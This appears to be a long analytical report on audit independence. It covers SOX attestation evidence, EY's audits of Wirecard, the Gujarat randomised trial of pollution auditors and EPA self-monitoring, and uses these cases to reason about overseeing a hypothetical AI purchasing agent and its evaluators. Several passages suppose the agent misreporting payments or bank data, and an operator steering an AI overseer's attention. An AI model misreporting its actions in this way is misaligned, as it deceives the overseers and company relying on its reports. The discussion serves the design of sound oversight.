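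Restatements are also an imperfect measure, because a company only restates errors that somebody finds. SEC officials told GAO that the chance of detection may differ between exempt and non-exempt companies. If attesting auditors find more old errors, their clients will restate more often and look worse, while exempt companies whose errors stay hidden will look better than they are. Both effects would make attestation appear less useful than it is.

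GAO studied the subject again in 2025, using a sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 per cent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59 per cent). GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent companies in general. It also contains only companies that restated, so it can't show whether attestation prevents restatements.

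### The cost of weaknesses that nobody disclosed

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They weighed this saving against an estimated $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to fix their control weaknesses. They also estimated that undisclosed weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in companies' market value.

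To estimate the savings, the researchers compared how quickly audit fees grew at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014, according to a summary by freewritings.law (2018), a legal blog. The SEC adds that the non-exempt companies were also small, with market values below $300 million, and that their fees rose by an average of $73,165 a year more than those of the exempt companies. Comparing growth in fees removes any constant difference between the two groups, but it doesn't account for differences in how fast the companies were expanding, and a company that is expanding quickly may need a more expensive audit anyway.

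The estimate of the costs is less certain. Poor controls can damage a business, for example when a company buys stock it already has because it doesn't know what is in its warehouse. But nobody can directly count weaknesses that companies failed to disclose, so the researchers had to infer which companies had them. Badly run companies also tend to have both poor controls and poor results, and an attestation wouldn't have made all of them well run.

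Even if the true loss were little more than half of $719 million, it would still match the savings in fees. The $935 million should not simply be added to the losses, because the shares would have fallen eventually and the delay mostly moved money from people who bought too early to people who sold in time. The delay still harmed the buyers, who had relied on a false report.

All exempt companies save on audit fees, while the costs of the exemption come from the ones that misreport. An honest company with good controls probably gains from the exemption, but investors can't easily tell it apart from a company whose managers falsely claim that their controls are good too.

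### The 2020 exemption

In 2020 the SEC exempted more companies from auditor attestation, broadly those with less than $100 million in annual revenue and less than $700 million in public float. This gave researchers a better test, because these companies had been getting attestations and the rule changed for reasons unrelated to how well any one of them was run.

McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2024) compared the newly exempt companies with companies that still needed an attestation. According to the SEC's description of the study in its 2026 proposal, attestation became much less common in the exempt group, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how often managers disclosed material weaknesses or in the quality of financial reports.

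This is the best evidence against the requirement and deserves more weight than the raw comparisons, but it has limits. Low-revenue companies, many of them biotechnology firms still developing their first product, have relatively simple accounts. They had also recently been through an attestation, and good controls don't fail as soon as an auditor stops testing them. The SEC likewise expects any effect of its own proposal on controls to be gradual.

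Part of the study's evidence also depends on what managers disclosed. If controls got worse and managers didn't notice or didn't disclose it, the number of disclosed weaknesses would stay the same. The finding on the quality of financial reports avoids this problem, so it is more persuasive.

Auditors who attest to controls also miss many problems. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate unreliable accounts. Only 34 per cent had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Auditors had told the other 66 per cent that their controls were fine, and revised that opinion after the problem became public. A 2017 study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in only 36 of them.

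Both studies started with companies that had gone wrong, so they leave out the cases where an auditor found a weakness early and managers fixed it. Even so, an investor who treated a clean attestation as proof that the accounts were right would have been badly misled. This may be partly because an auditor can test a control carefully and still rely on false evidence, as later happened at the German payments company Wirecard.

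Together, the studies suggest that attestation has a modest average benefit, most of which comes from a minority of companies whose managers would otherwise have reported wrongly. The 2020 results make a large average effect unlikely, at least for small companies that have simple accounts and already get an outside audit.

### What the attestation costs

Companies pay their auditor one fee for the combined audit, so nobody knows exactly what the attestation costs. GAO instead looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they changed status. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, possibly because some companies had paid their auditors for a trial run.

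GAO surveyed companies for its 2013 report, but only a quarter replied. Respondents with market values below $10 billion estimated that they spent an average of about $350,000 on attestation in 2012, or 29 per cent of their audit fees. Of the companies that got attestations, an estimated 80 per cent thought their controls had improved as a result, but fewer than half thought they had become better at preventing and detecting fraud.

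These sums matter far more to small companies. In *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012) found that smaller firms paid proportionately more to have their controls audited. They saw this as some support for the exemption, but acknowledged that they had not shown that the costs exceeded the benefits. For a company with $5 million in revenue, $219,000 would be more than 4 per cent of that revenue. One biotechnology company said its exemption would free about $1 million for research in 2020.

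Companies may also be paying for audit work that adds little. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while its fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's growing demands for documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard hadn't changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. Either way, more hours don't necessarily make an audit better, and software could probably do some of the work.

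Few exempt companies volunteer for an attestation. The share peaked at about 7 per cent in 2009, and the SEC puts it below 6 per cent in 2024. The SEC interprets this to mean that most companies think the cost exceeds the benefit, and it considers managers usually best placed to judge. But it also recognises that managers' interests can differ from shareholders', and that companies may ignore benefits that go to investors in general. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profits has a reason not to pay someone to look for errors in them. The low number of volunteers is therefore better evidence of what managers want than of whether attestation is worth having.

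### The 2026 proposal

The exemption thresholds did not change in 2025, but the SEC proposed a very large change in May 2026. Under the existing rules, a company is exempt if its public float is below $75 million, or if its float is below $700 million and its annual revenue is below $100 million. Recently listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion can also be exempt for up to five years.

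Under the SEC's proposal, only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion and at least five years as a reporting company would need an outside auditor's attestation of their controls. Another 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60 per cent of those that must have one now. Managers would still have to assess their companies' controls. Banks could still need an attestation under separate banking rules.

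The SEC had not adopted the proposal by autumn 2026. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reported in September that accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. That is roughly $250,000 for each company the proposal would exempt, close to GAO's estimate of what an attestation costs. The firms may be right to warn about investor protection, but they have a large financial interest in the outcome.

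The SEC argues that the companies still covered would represent 93.5 per cent of the total public float. It expects the newly exempt companies to need less checking than today's exempt ones because they are larger and attract more attention from analysts, journalists and big investors. But the SEC concedes that the newly exempt companies' controls may be good partly because auditors have been testing them. Analysts and journalists mostly work from what a company publishes, so they would find it hard to notice when its managers overstate how well its controls work.

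Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the proposal, objects that many of these companies are not small. GE Vernova, an energy equipment business that General Electric spun off, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It would lose its attestation requirement because it has reported as a separate company for less than five years. Georgiev supports simpler categories but wants companies like this to keep their current status during the changeover. That seems right, since the usual argument about cost hardly applies to a company with $38 billion in annual revenue.

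When the SEC exempted some companies from auditor attestation in 2020, attestation rates among them dropped significantly, even though they had already paid the start-up costs. The SEC still expects some newly exempt companies to keep their attestations because they have paid those costs too. That is plausible for companies whose investors insist on attestation.

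## Wirecard: an independent auditor that relied on evidence from its client

Wirecard was a German payments company, and its outside auditor, EY, is one of the world's four largest accounting firms. EY had a legal duty to be independent and could refuse to approve Wirecard's accounts. It approved them for years, although they included as much as €1 billion that Wirecard falsely claimed to have in a Singapore bank. EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank. A Singapore court later convicted the trustee of falsifying his letters.

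### Cash in somebody else's account

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. In countries where it had no licence, it worked through partner companies, including several in Asia. Wirecard said money from this business sat in escrow accounts, where a trustee holds money for other parties until they settle what they owe each other. This made the cash harder to check, because a company can normally ask its own bank to confirm its balance, but here the bank's customer was supposedly the trustee.

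The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a small accounting company in Singapore. Between March 2016 and April 2018, its director, R Shanmugaratnam, issued 13 letters stating that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion for Wirecard, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). The letters cover three financial years, so the total may count some of the supposed money more than once.

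### What EY accepted

On 23 February 2016, EY sensibly asked Citadelle to confirm the balance of every account it held for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015. Alkhatib (2026), in *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard*, uses court documents to describe what happened next. In March, Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, sent Shanmugaratnam draft wording for the reply. Shanmugaratnam copied it onto Citadelle's letterhead and emailed three letters directly to EY on 29 March. Each letter gave the balance of one account, ranging from €30 million to more than €66 million, but Citadelle held no such sums.

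Wirecard had written the reply that an outside firm sent to EY. The reply looked like good evidence because EY had written to the firm and received it directly from them.

EY also had a warning in late March, when Shanmugaratnam gave it a written answer that didn't support Wirecard's story, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard's managers scrambled for an explanation, and he then told EY that he did hold the cash. Once he had changed his answer about that much money, the obvious next step for EY was to ask the bank.

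In May 2016 Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran a Wirecard subsidiary in Dubai, emailed Shanmugaratnam the wording for letters about two more supposed balances, and Shanmugaratnam sent the finished letters back to Bellenhaus. If EY received those letters from Wirecard, then Wirecard had drafted, requested and delivered them.

People with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check directly with OCBC, the bank where the money was supposed to be. The Irish Times carried the story as *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, adding that EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. As PYMNTS reported, an auditor at a rival firm pointed out that students learn to get independent confirmation of bank balances before anything else.

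EY's staff also had doubts about Wirecard's sales. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, gives the dates in its judgment *Auskunfts- und Einsichtsrechte des Insolvenzverwalters gegenüber Wirtschaftsprüfern* (2025). On 16 March 2017, EY told Wirecard that it had no adequate proof of some revenue booked in 2015 and 2016, and that it might have to qualify its opinion. It repeated the threat on 29 March, but gave the accounts a clean opinion on 5 April. A German parliamentary committee later wrote that it could not understand how EY had been able to do so.

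In September 2016, Wirecard also hired EY, its auditor, to investigate claims that the group had overpaid for three Indian companies. The investigation stopped in 2018 after Wirecard's management board pushed to end it.

One of EY's defences is that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. But bank secrecy protects the customer, who can normally waive it. Wirecard could have told Citadelle to let OCBC answer EY's questions, and if either had refused, EY could have declined to approve the accounts. EY's other defence is that criminals deceived everyone, including EY. The National's *EY partner says firm fell victim to criminals at Wirecard* quotes Christian Orth, a senior EY partner, saying this to the parliamentary committee. That is a fair defence of EY's trust in the letters of March 2016, since few auditors expect an accountant to lie to them on letterhead, but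 it doesn't explain why nobody rang the bank in the next three years.

A reply from OCBC would probably have ended the matter. Fortune (2020) reported that, according to OCBC, no such escrow account had ever existed.

### KPMG asks for the originals

In October 2019, after the Financial Times alleged that much of Wirecard's Asian business was fictitious, Wirecard hired KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms, for a special audit. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) is dated 27 April 2020.

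KPMG tried to redo the work from original evidence but mostly couldn't. It never received bank statements showing that about €1 billion had reached one of the trustees, and it couldn't establish whether the confirmations sent to EY were reliable. The NZ Herald reported that in some cases KPMG had only screenshots. Wirecard's partner companies wouldn't cooperate fully, so KPMG had no transaction data from them for 2016 to 2018, according to Banking Day's *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation*.

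Before KPMG's report came out, Wirecard told investors in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. Wirecard's shares fell 26 per cent on the day investors read the report. The following week, Wirecard argued in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that KPMG had verified the revenue. Wirecard also listed balance confirmations from the trustees and partners among the documents it had supplied, but KPMG couldn't establish that those confirmations were reliable.

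KPMG reported how little of the evidence it could verify. This didn't prove fraud, but it was more useful to investors than EY's clean opinions had been.

By then the cash had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, but both denied that it had ever entered the country. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY would not approve its 2019 accounts, because EY could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion in the trustee accounts. This sum was about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet, according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

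### The regulator and the courts

Germany's audit regulator took almost three years to rule on EY's work. In March 2023 the Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in EY's 2016, 2017 and 2018 audits of Wirecard and its bank. It fined EY €500,000 and five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. It also barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of "public-interest" companies, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, but let it keep its existing clients. Seven other auditors gave up their licences, which automatically ended their cases without a decision.

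The regulator did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). That left the courts to determine who should compensate investors, which they are still doing as of December 2026.

- The Bundesgerichtshof ruled in November 2025 against shareholders who wanted a share of what remains of Wirecard. About 50,000 had filed claims, according to Deloitte Legal's *Federal Court of Justice leaves Wirecard-shareholders out in the cold* (2025). This makes EY, which is solvent, a more important target.
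- In December 2025 the same court ordered EY to open its files on the audits for 2016 to 2019 to Wirecard's insolvency administrator. It rejected the demand to see the files for 2014 and 2015.
- In October 2026 it held that investors can't sue EY through the collective case over Wirecard's false accounts. Knauth (2026), in *Wirecard-Skandal*, explains the reasoning: that procedure covers false information given to the market, and Wirecard's executives, not EY, had published the accounts. Investors can still bring separate suits over EY's failures as an auditor, and their lawyers want to restart the ones that judges had put on hold.
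- In January 2026 a Singapore court sentenced Shanmugaratnam to 10 years in prison and James O'Sullivan, a British businessman who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half. Both said they would appeal.
- Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 and maintains that he was a victim of the fraud. In September 2026 the judges called that baseless, as the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported. They plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). Marsalek is a fugitive.

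### Why it matters who delivers the document

Auditors give more weight to a document they obtain directly from an outside party than to the same document passed on by the client. The client may be honest, but anyone who handles a document has a chance to alter it, and the client has the most to gain from doing so.

International Standard on Auditing 505, *External Confirmations*, covers written replies that outside parties send directly to the auditor. It has applied to audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009. The auditor must keep control of the exchange by deciding what to ask and whom to ask, addressing the request properly, and sending it. If the reply looks doubtful, the auditor must get more evidence. The auditing blog Ciferi describes relying on a client's screenshots instead of a confirmation as "accepting management's assertion as evidence of management's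 assertion".

The part about addresses comes from experience. Before the Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003, it gave its auditors an address for confirming an account. According to Fortune, the address belonged to one of Parmalat's own lawyers.

In March 2016 EY sent its own request and got a direct reply, but it asked the wrong party. Citadelle could describe what it claimed to hold, but only OCBC could show whether the money was there. Citadelle also wanted to keep Wirecard's business, and an outside party that depends on the client is an unreliable source even when it replies directly to the auditor.

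The international standard leaves auditors to judge when they need a confirmation, but the US rules are now stricter about cash. For financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the PCAOB's revised standard on confirmations, AS 2310, requires auditors to get a confirmation of cash held by a third party or look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outside source, such as the bank.

A second PCAOB change covers electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and gives to its auditor, such as a file of bank transactions. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company altered it, or test the controls meant to prevent this. The change applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most auditors will first use it on accounts for 2026. Neither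 US rule applied to EY's work for Wirecard.

### The purchasing agent's dashboard and the bank's records

Suppose the purchasing company's dashboard shows that the agent paid £200,000 to a packaging supplier in March, with three-way matching complete and no exceptions. The auditor could take a screenshot of the dashboard or export its data to a spreadsheet. Both come from the operator, so an exception that an administrator had deleted would be missing from both, even though the export looks more rigorous.

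The auditor could also ask the company for its bank statements. These are better evidence because the bank produced them, but the company could edit them before handing them over, so the auditor would have to test for changes. Getting the records directly from the bank, along with a list of every account in the company's name, would be simpler. The list would also reveal a second account that the agent's log had left out.

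If someone had replaced the supplier's account number with their own, even the bank's own records might look fine at first, because they would show £200,000 leaving the account on the right day. To detect the fraud, the auditor needs the supplier to give its real account number and say whether anyone has paid the invoice. The auditor should also find the supplier's contact details independently, since whoever changed the account number on the dashboard could have changed the email address too.

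A supplier can lie as Citadelle did, especially if it is sharing the proceeds with someone in the accounts department. The bank has much less reason to lie, but it doesn't know whether the boxes ever arrived, so the auditor can't rely on it alone.

An auditor could use software to compare each of the year's 156,000 payments with data directly from the bank, and could write to suppliers about a sample of the payments. The software shouldn't receive the bank's data through the agent's own connection, because an agent that misreports a payment could also misreport the bank's data.

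### Would automated matching have caught Wirecard?

Continuous automated monitoring might well have exposed the fraud years sooner. A program that compared Wirecard's books with OCBC's records every day would have found nothing to match from the first day, because there was no account. It would also have improved on even a properly done annual confirmation, which covers the balance on a single date. A company can borrow money on 30 December, have the bank confirm the balance on the 31st, and return the money in January. Daily matching makes this kind of deception much harder.

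But OCBC would have had to give the program direct access to the account, and Shanmugaratnam would have had to consent, since the supposed customer was Citadelle. If Wirecard had instead connected the program to a feed of balances from Citadelle, or uploaded the trustee's letters each month, the program would have reported a perfect match for as long as Shanmugaratnam kept sending false figures, even if it checked them every hour.

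With direct access, however, one enquiry in 2016 would have been enough, and EY could have made it without new software. Automation would have helped mainly by requiring somebody to arrange the connection, so Wirecard and its trustee would have had to explain why they couldn't.

Someone would still have had to act on the answer. If Wirecard's managers had owned the program, its alerts could have gone to Marsalek, who was drafting the false letters. If EY had owned it, the alerts would have gone to people who knew in March 2017 that they lacked proof for some of Wirecard's revenue and signed the accounts less than three weeks later.

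## The Gujarat experiment: changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Wirecard chose and paid its own auditor, EY, as companies do nearly everywhere. A decade before Wirecard collapsed, four economists tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have outside audits of their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial. About half the factories lost control over who audited them and what the auditor earned, and a second team re-measured some of the auditor's readings. These auditors became much more truthful, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

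### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds development research and helped pay for the trial. The High Court ordered the worst-polluting kinds of plant to have a yearly outside audit, in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

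The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, which is stricter than the American rule, which lets a firm stay indefinitely. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

But the prices were suspiciously low. Plants and auditors told the researchers that 10,000 rupees, about $200, could buy a report. Plants that stayed in the old system during the trial reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers. The board considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the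 audits because the board wasn't following up on them, but the court refused.

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
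- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, at the same points in the plant and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year only, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay didn't change.

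For each pollutant, the researchers scored accuracy like this:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

The researchers divided each error by the standard deviation, a measure of how much readings usually vary, to put different pollutants on one scale. They averaged the errors for water pollutants and for air pollutants, then averaged the two results. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score well. This probably did little harm in Gujarat, where auditors who erred usually understated pollution.

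Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors there didn't know that anyone might check their readings, and the results didn't affect their pay.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19 per cent of plants were in that range and 59 per cent were over the limit.

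Unlike the auditors' readings, the repeat readings did not bunch just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been aiming to comply as cheaply as possible. The auditors had apparently picked numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they stood out. They even overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, presumably because inventing a typical figure cost less than measuring a low one.

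The table covers eight pollutants, five in water and three in air. The percentages for the new system follow from the paper's regression estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Repeat readings within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 36.7% | 17.9% |
| Repeat readings just below the limit | 9.7% | 9.4% |
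| Average gap between auditors' and repeat readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Auditors in the old system overstated compliance by almost 29 percentage points, and those in the new system by about 5. The paper's headline result, an 80 per cent fall in false reports of compliance, comes from this difference. Some false reporting continued even with random assignment, repeat measurements and bonuses.

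Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and the same firms reported fewer plants as compliant when they worked under the new one. This means that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors, and that a firm's honesty depended heavily on who was paying and checking it. The evidence is weaker when the researchers also subtract the repeat readings, because far fewer plants had them. The estimated improvement within firms is then still sizeable, but it is not statistically significant by the usual test.

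### Cleaner water from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants. That figure doesn't appear in the 2013 paper, whose own results are a safer guide.

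A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the average reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations, so the readings were probably real.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly far above the limit and stayed above it, which makes sense because they risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but rarely did so when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

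The researchers estimate the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these numbers are far from definitive. Their estimate of what plants spent on cutting pollution includes only equipment.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the changes, because plants in the new system got all of them at once. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately. They also thought some of the changes would achieve little alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, occasional repeat measurements won't stop auditors from competing to be lenient. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. And assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee doesn't cover the work.

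The timing of the bonus gives some evidence about the effect of pay. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, with no such jump in the old system. But the researchers introduced the bonus everywhere at once, so the comparison relies on an estimate of what would have happened without it. The bonus also can't explain the whole effect, because auditors in the new system were already reporting higher readings than those in the old system during the first year.

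The evidence on repeat measurements is weaker. When the colleges began re-measuring plants in the old system, audit firms reported more accurately at other plants in that system if one of their clients had recently been re-measured. The researchers call this result tentative, but it fits the idea that auditors behave better once they realise someone may check their work.

Gujarat's regulator adopted only part of the package. The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, didn't approve the changes until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie found that in 2019 the board's officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending someone to measure again. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests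 that the board may lack staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted.

Gujarat had thus changed who chooses and pays the auditor without adding re-performance, a combination the trial never tested. India's national Environment Audit Rules assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). A government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. On the economists' reasoning, how well the rules work will depend largely on whether the fee covers the work and whether that monitoring includes fresh measurements.

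### More inspections, little improvement

The board also sends its own inspectors to plants, and the same economists tested whether more visits would help. They ran this experiment alongside the audit trial but published it five years later. J-PAL's summary of the design, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, describes 960 plants in three districts. The researchers assigned 481 to receive extra inspections and left 479 under the board's usual practice. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, an average of about three a year. The board couldn't choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

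Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, attribute this to poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The extra visits were random and found fewer extreme violators. Using a model of the board's choices, the economists estimated that inspections targeted by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits achieved little.

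In the audit trial, random checks were part of a successful package and were meant to catch false readings, which were common in the old audit system. If 29 per cent of an auditor's readings falsely show compliance, five readings picked at random have about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one false one. Random plant visits, by contrast, were meant to find extreme polluters. These were much rarer, so the visits mostly went to plants that the board had little reason to punish.

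Random sampling is just as poor at finding the purchasing agent's few fraudulent payments, but it is a good way to find out whether an examiner is honest. If someone redoes a fifth of the examiner's cases, chosen at random, the examiner can't know which conclusions are safe to fake.

The inspection results also support better monitoring. The board had poor information about pollution but still targeted its visits better than a random draw would have. The economists concluded that better information would reduce emissions, and continuous sensors could supply it. An AI overseer could similarly use an operator's alerts to decide where to look, but an operator that controls the alerts can steer the overseer away from the operator's worst problems. A few random examinations would help reveal such steering.

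### Hiring someone to evaluate an agent

If the purchasing company hires an evaluator to test its agent, sets the scope and decides whether to renew the contract, the evaluator has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat's old system.

Some writers on AI governance want to take these decisions away from operators. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that AI developers may select favourable auditors, and that auditors may be barred from disclosing the flaws they find. It proposes that auditors not chosen by the developer get access to a model before its full release. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. The Gujarat trial supports both ideas, but only as parts of a package that also included repeat measurements.

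Brundage and colleagues put more weight on managing conflicts of interest. They want public registers of conflicts, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling other services. They also say that an auditor's pay should not depend on the audit's results. Gujarat's bonus is compatible with that, because it rewarded auditors for matching the repeat measurements whether the plant passed or failed. The old system's collapse is a reason to doubt safeguards that leave the choice of auditor with the customer, but not a decisive one, since Gujarat's safeguards were different and the board didn't enforce them properly.

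The trial did not test what happens when the operator sets the scope, because plants could not set it under either system. Gujarat's rules already fixed which pollutants to measure, how many visits to make and what the report should cover. If the purchasing company lets its evaluator see the main bank account but not the second one, even a randomly assigned evaluator on a fixed fee will report truthfully but cover only the main account. Someone other than the operator would also have to set the scope.

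Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it had room for. Brundage and colleagues worry that so few people can audit the most advanced AI that excluding everyone with ties to the developers could leave too few. Drawing at random from four evaluators who all hope to work for the operator later would give much less protection. Random assignment could also waste effort if each new evaluator needs months to understand the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

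Even truthful reports need to reach someone with the power to act on them. Gujarat's board was understaffed and responsible for about 20,000 plants, but it did impose penalties. Around a tenth of the plants that filed audits in the trial had had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before it began. An honest report on the purchasing agent would achieve less if nobody who read it could suspend the agent or take their business elsewhere.

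### When nobody can measure it again

The trial lasted two years, in two industrial regions of one state, and mostly involved small and medium-sized textile plants. Collusion between auditors and the people re-measuring their work could have developed later. Between 26 and 36 per cent of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system avoided filing. Auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder that day. The purchasing company could likewise tighten its agent's payment limit for the week of an evaluation.

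The biggest obstacle to copying the trial, however, is that pollution is unusually easy to check. A second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later and expect roughly the same reading. Some facts about an AI agent, such as which payments it made, can also be rechecked later.

Other questions call for judgement, such as whether forty missed duplicates amount to a failure of control, or whether the agent misled a supplier or just worded an email badly. Two honest evaluators may disagree on these, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the first one was lenient. A bonus for accuracy would then reward guessing what the second evaluator will think. Testing the agent again may not settle the matter either, because it can respond differently to the same request, and the operator may have changed its instructions since.

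A second evaluator could still confirm that the first had read the evidence and reported all of it. Any other protection would come mainly from controlling who assigns and pays the evaluator. The Gujarat trial did not test how well that works without repeat measurements.

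## Pollution monitors run by the polluter: power plants and Volkswagen

Coal-fired power stations in the United States measure their air pollution with their own instruments, and the government accepts the readings. This is probably the best working example of telemetry that an operator runs and a regulator relies on. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides how the plants measure, requires them to compare their monitors with a separate instrument, and makes gaps in the record expensive.

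The rules date from January 1993 and are called Part 75, after their place in the federal regulations. EPA wrote them for the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power stations. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains that the agency caps total emissions and divides the cap into allowances of one ton each. Plants can buy and sell allowances, but at the end of the year each plant must hold enough to cover its emissions. A plant that falls short pays a penalty and gives up some of its future allowances.

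A plant therefore has a reason to cheat. If it hides 1,000 tons of emissions, it keeps 1,000 allowances to sell. Other trading programmes have since adopted the same monitoring rules, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

### Checking the monitor against the chimney

In a typical coal plant, a probe takes gas from the chimney to an analyser, which measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide. Another monitor measures how fast the gas is flowing. A computer uses both measurements to calculate the plant's sulphur dioxide emissions for each hour. The EPA has to certify the system, and has to certify it again if the plant replaces the analyser or moves the probe.

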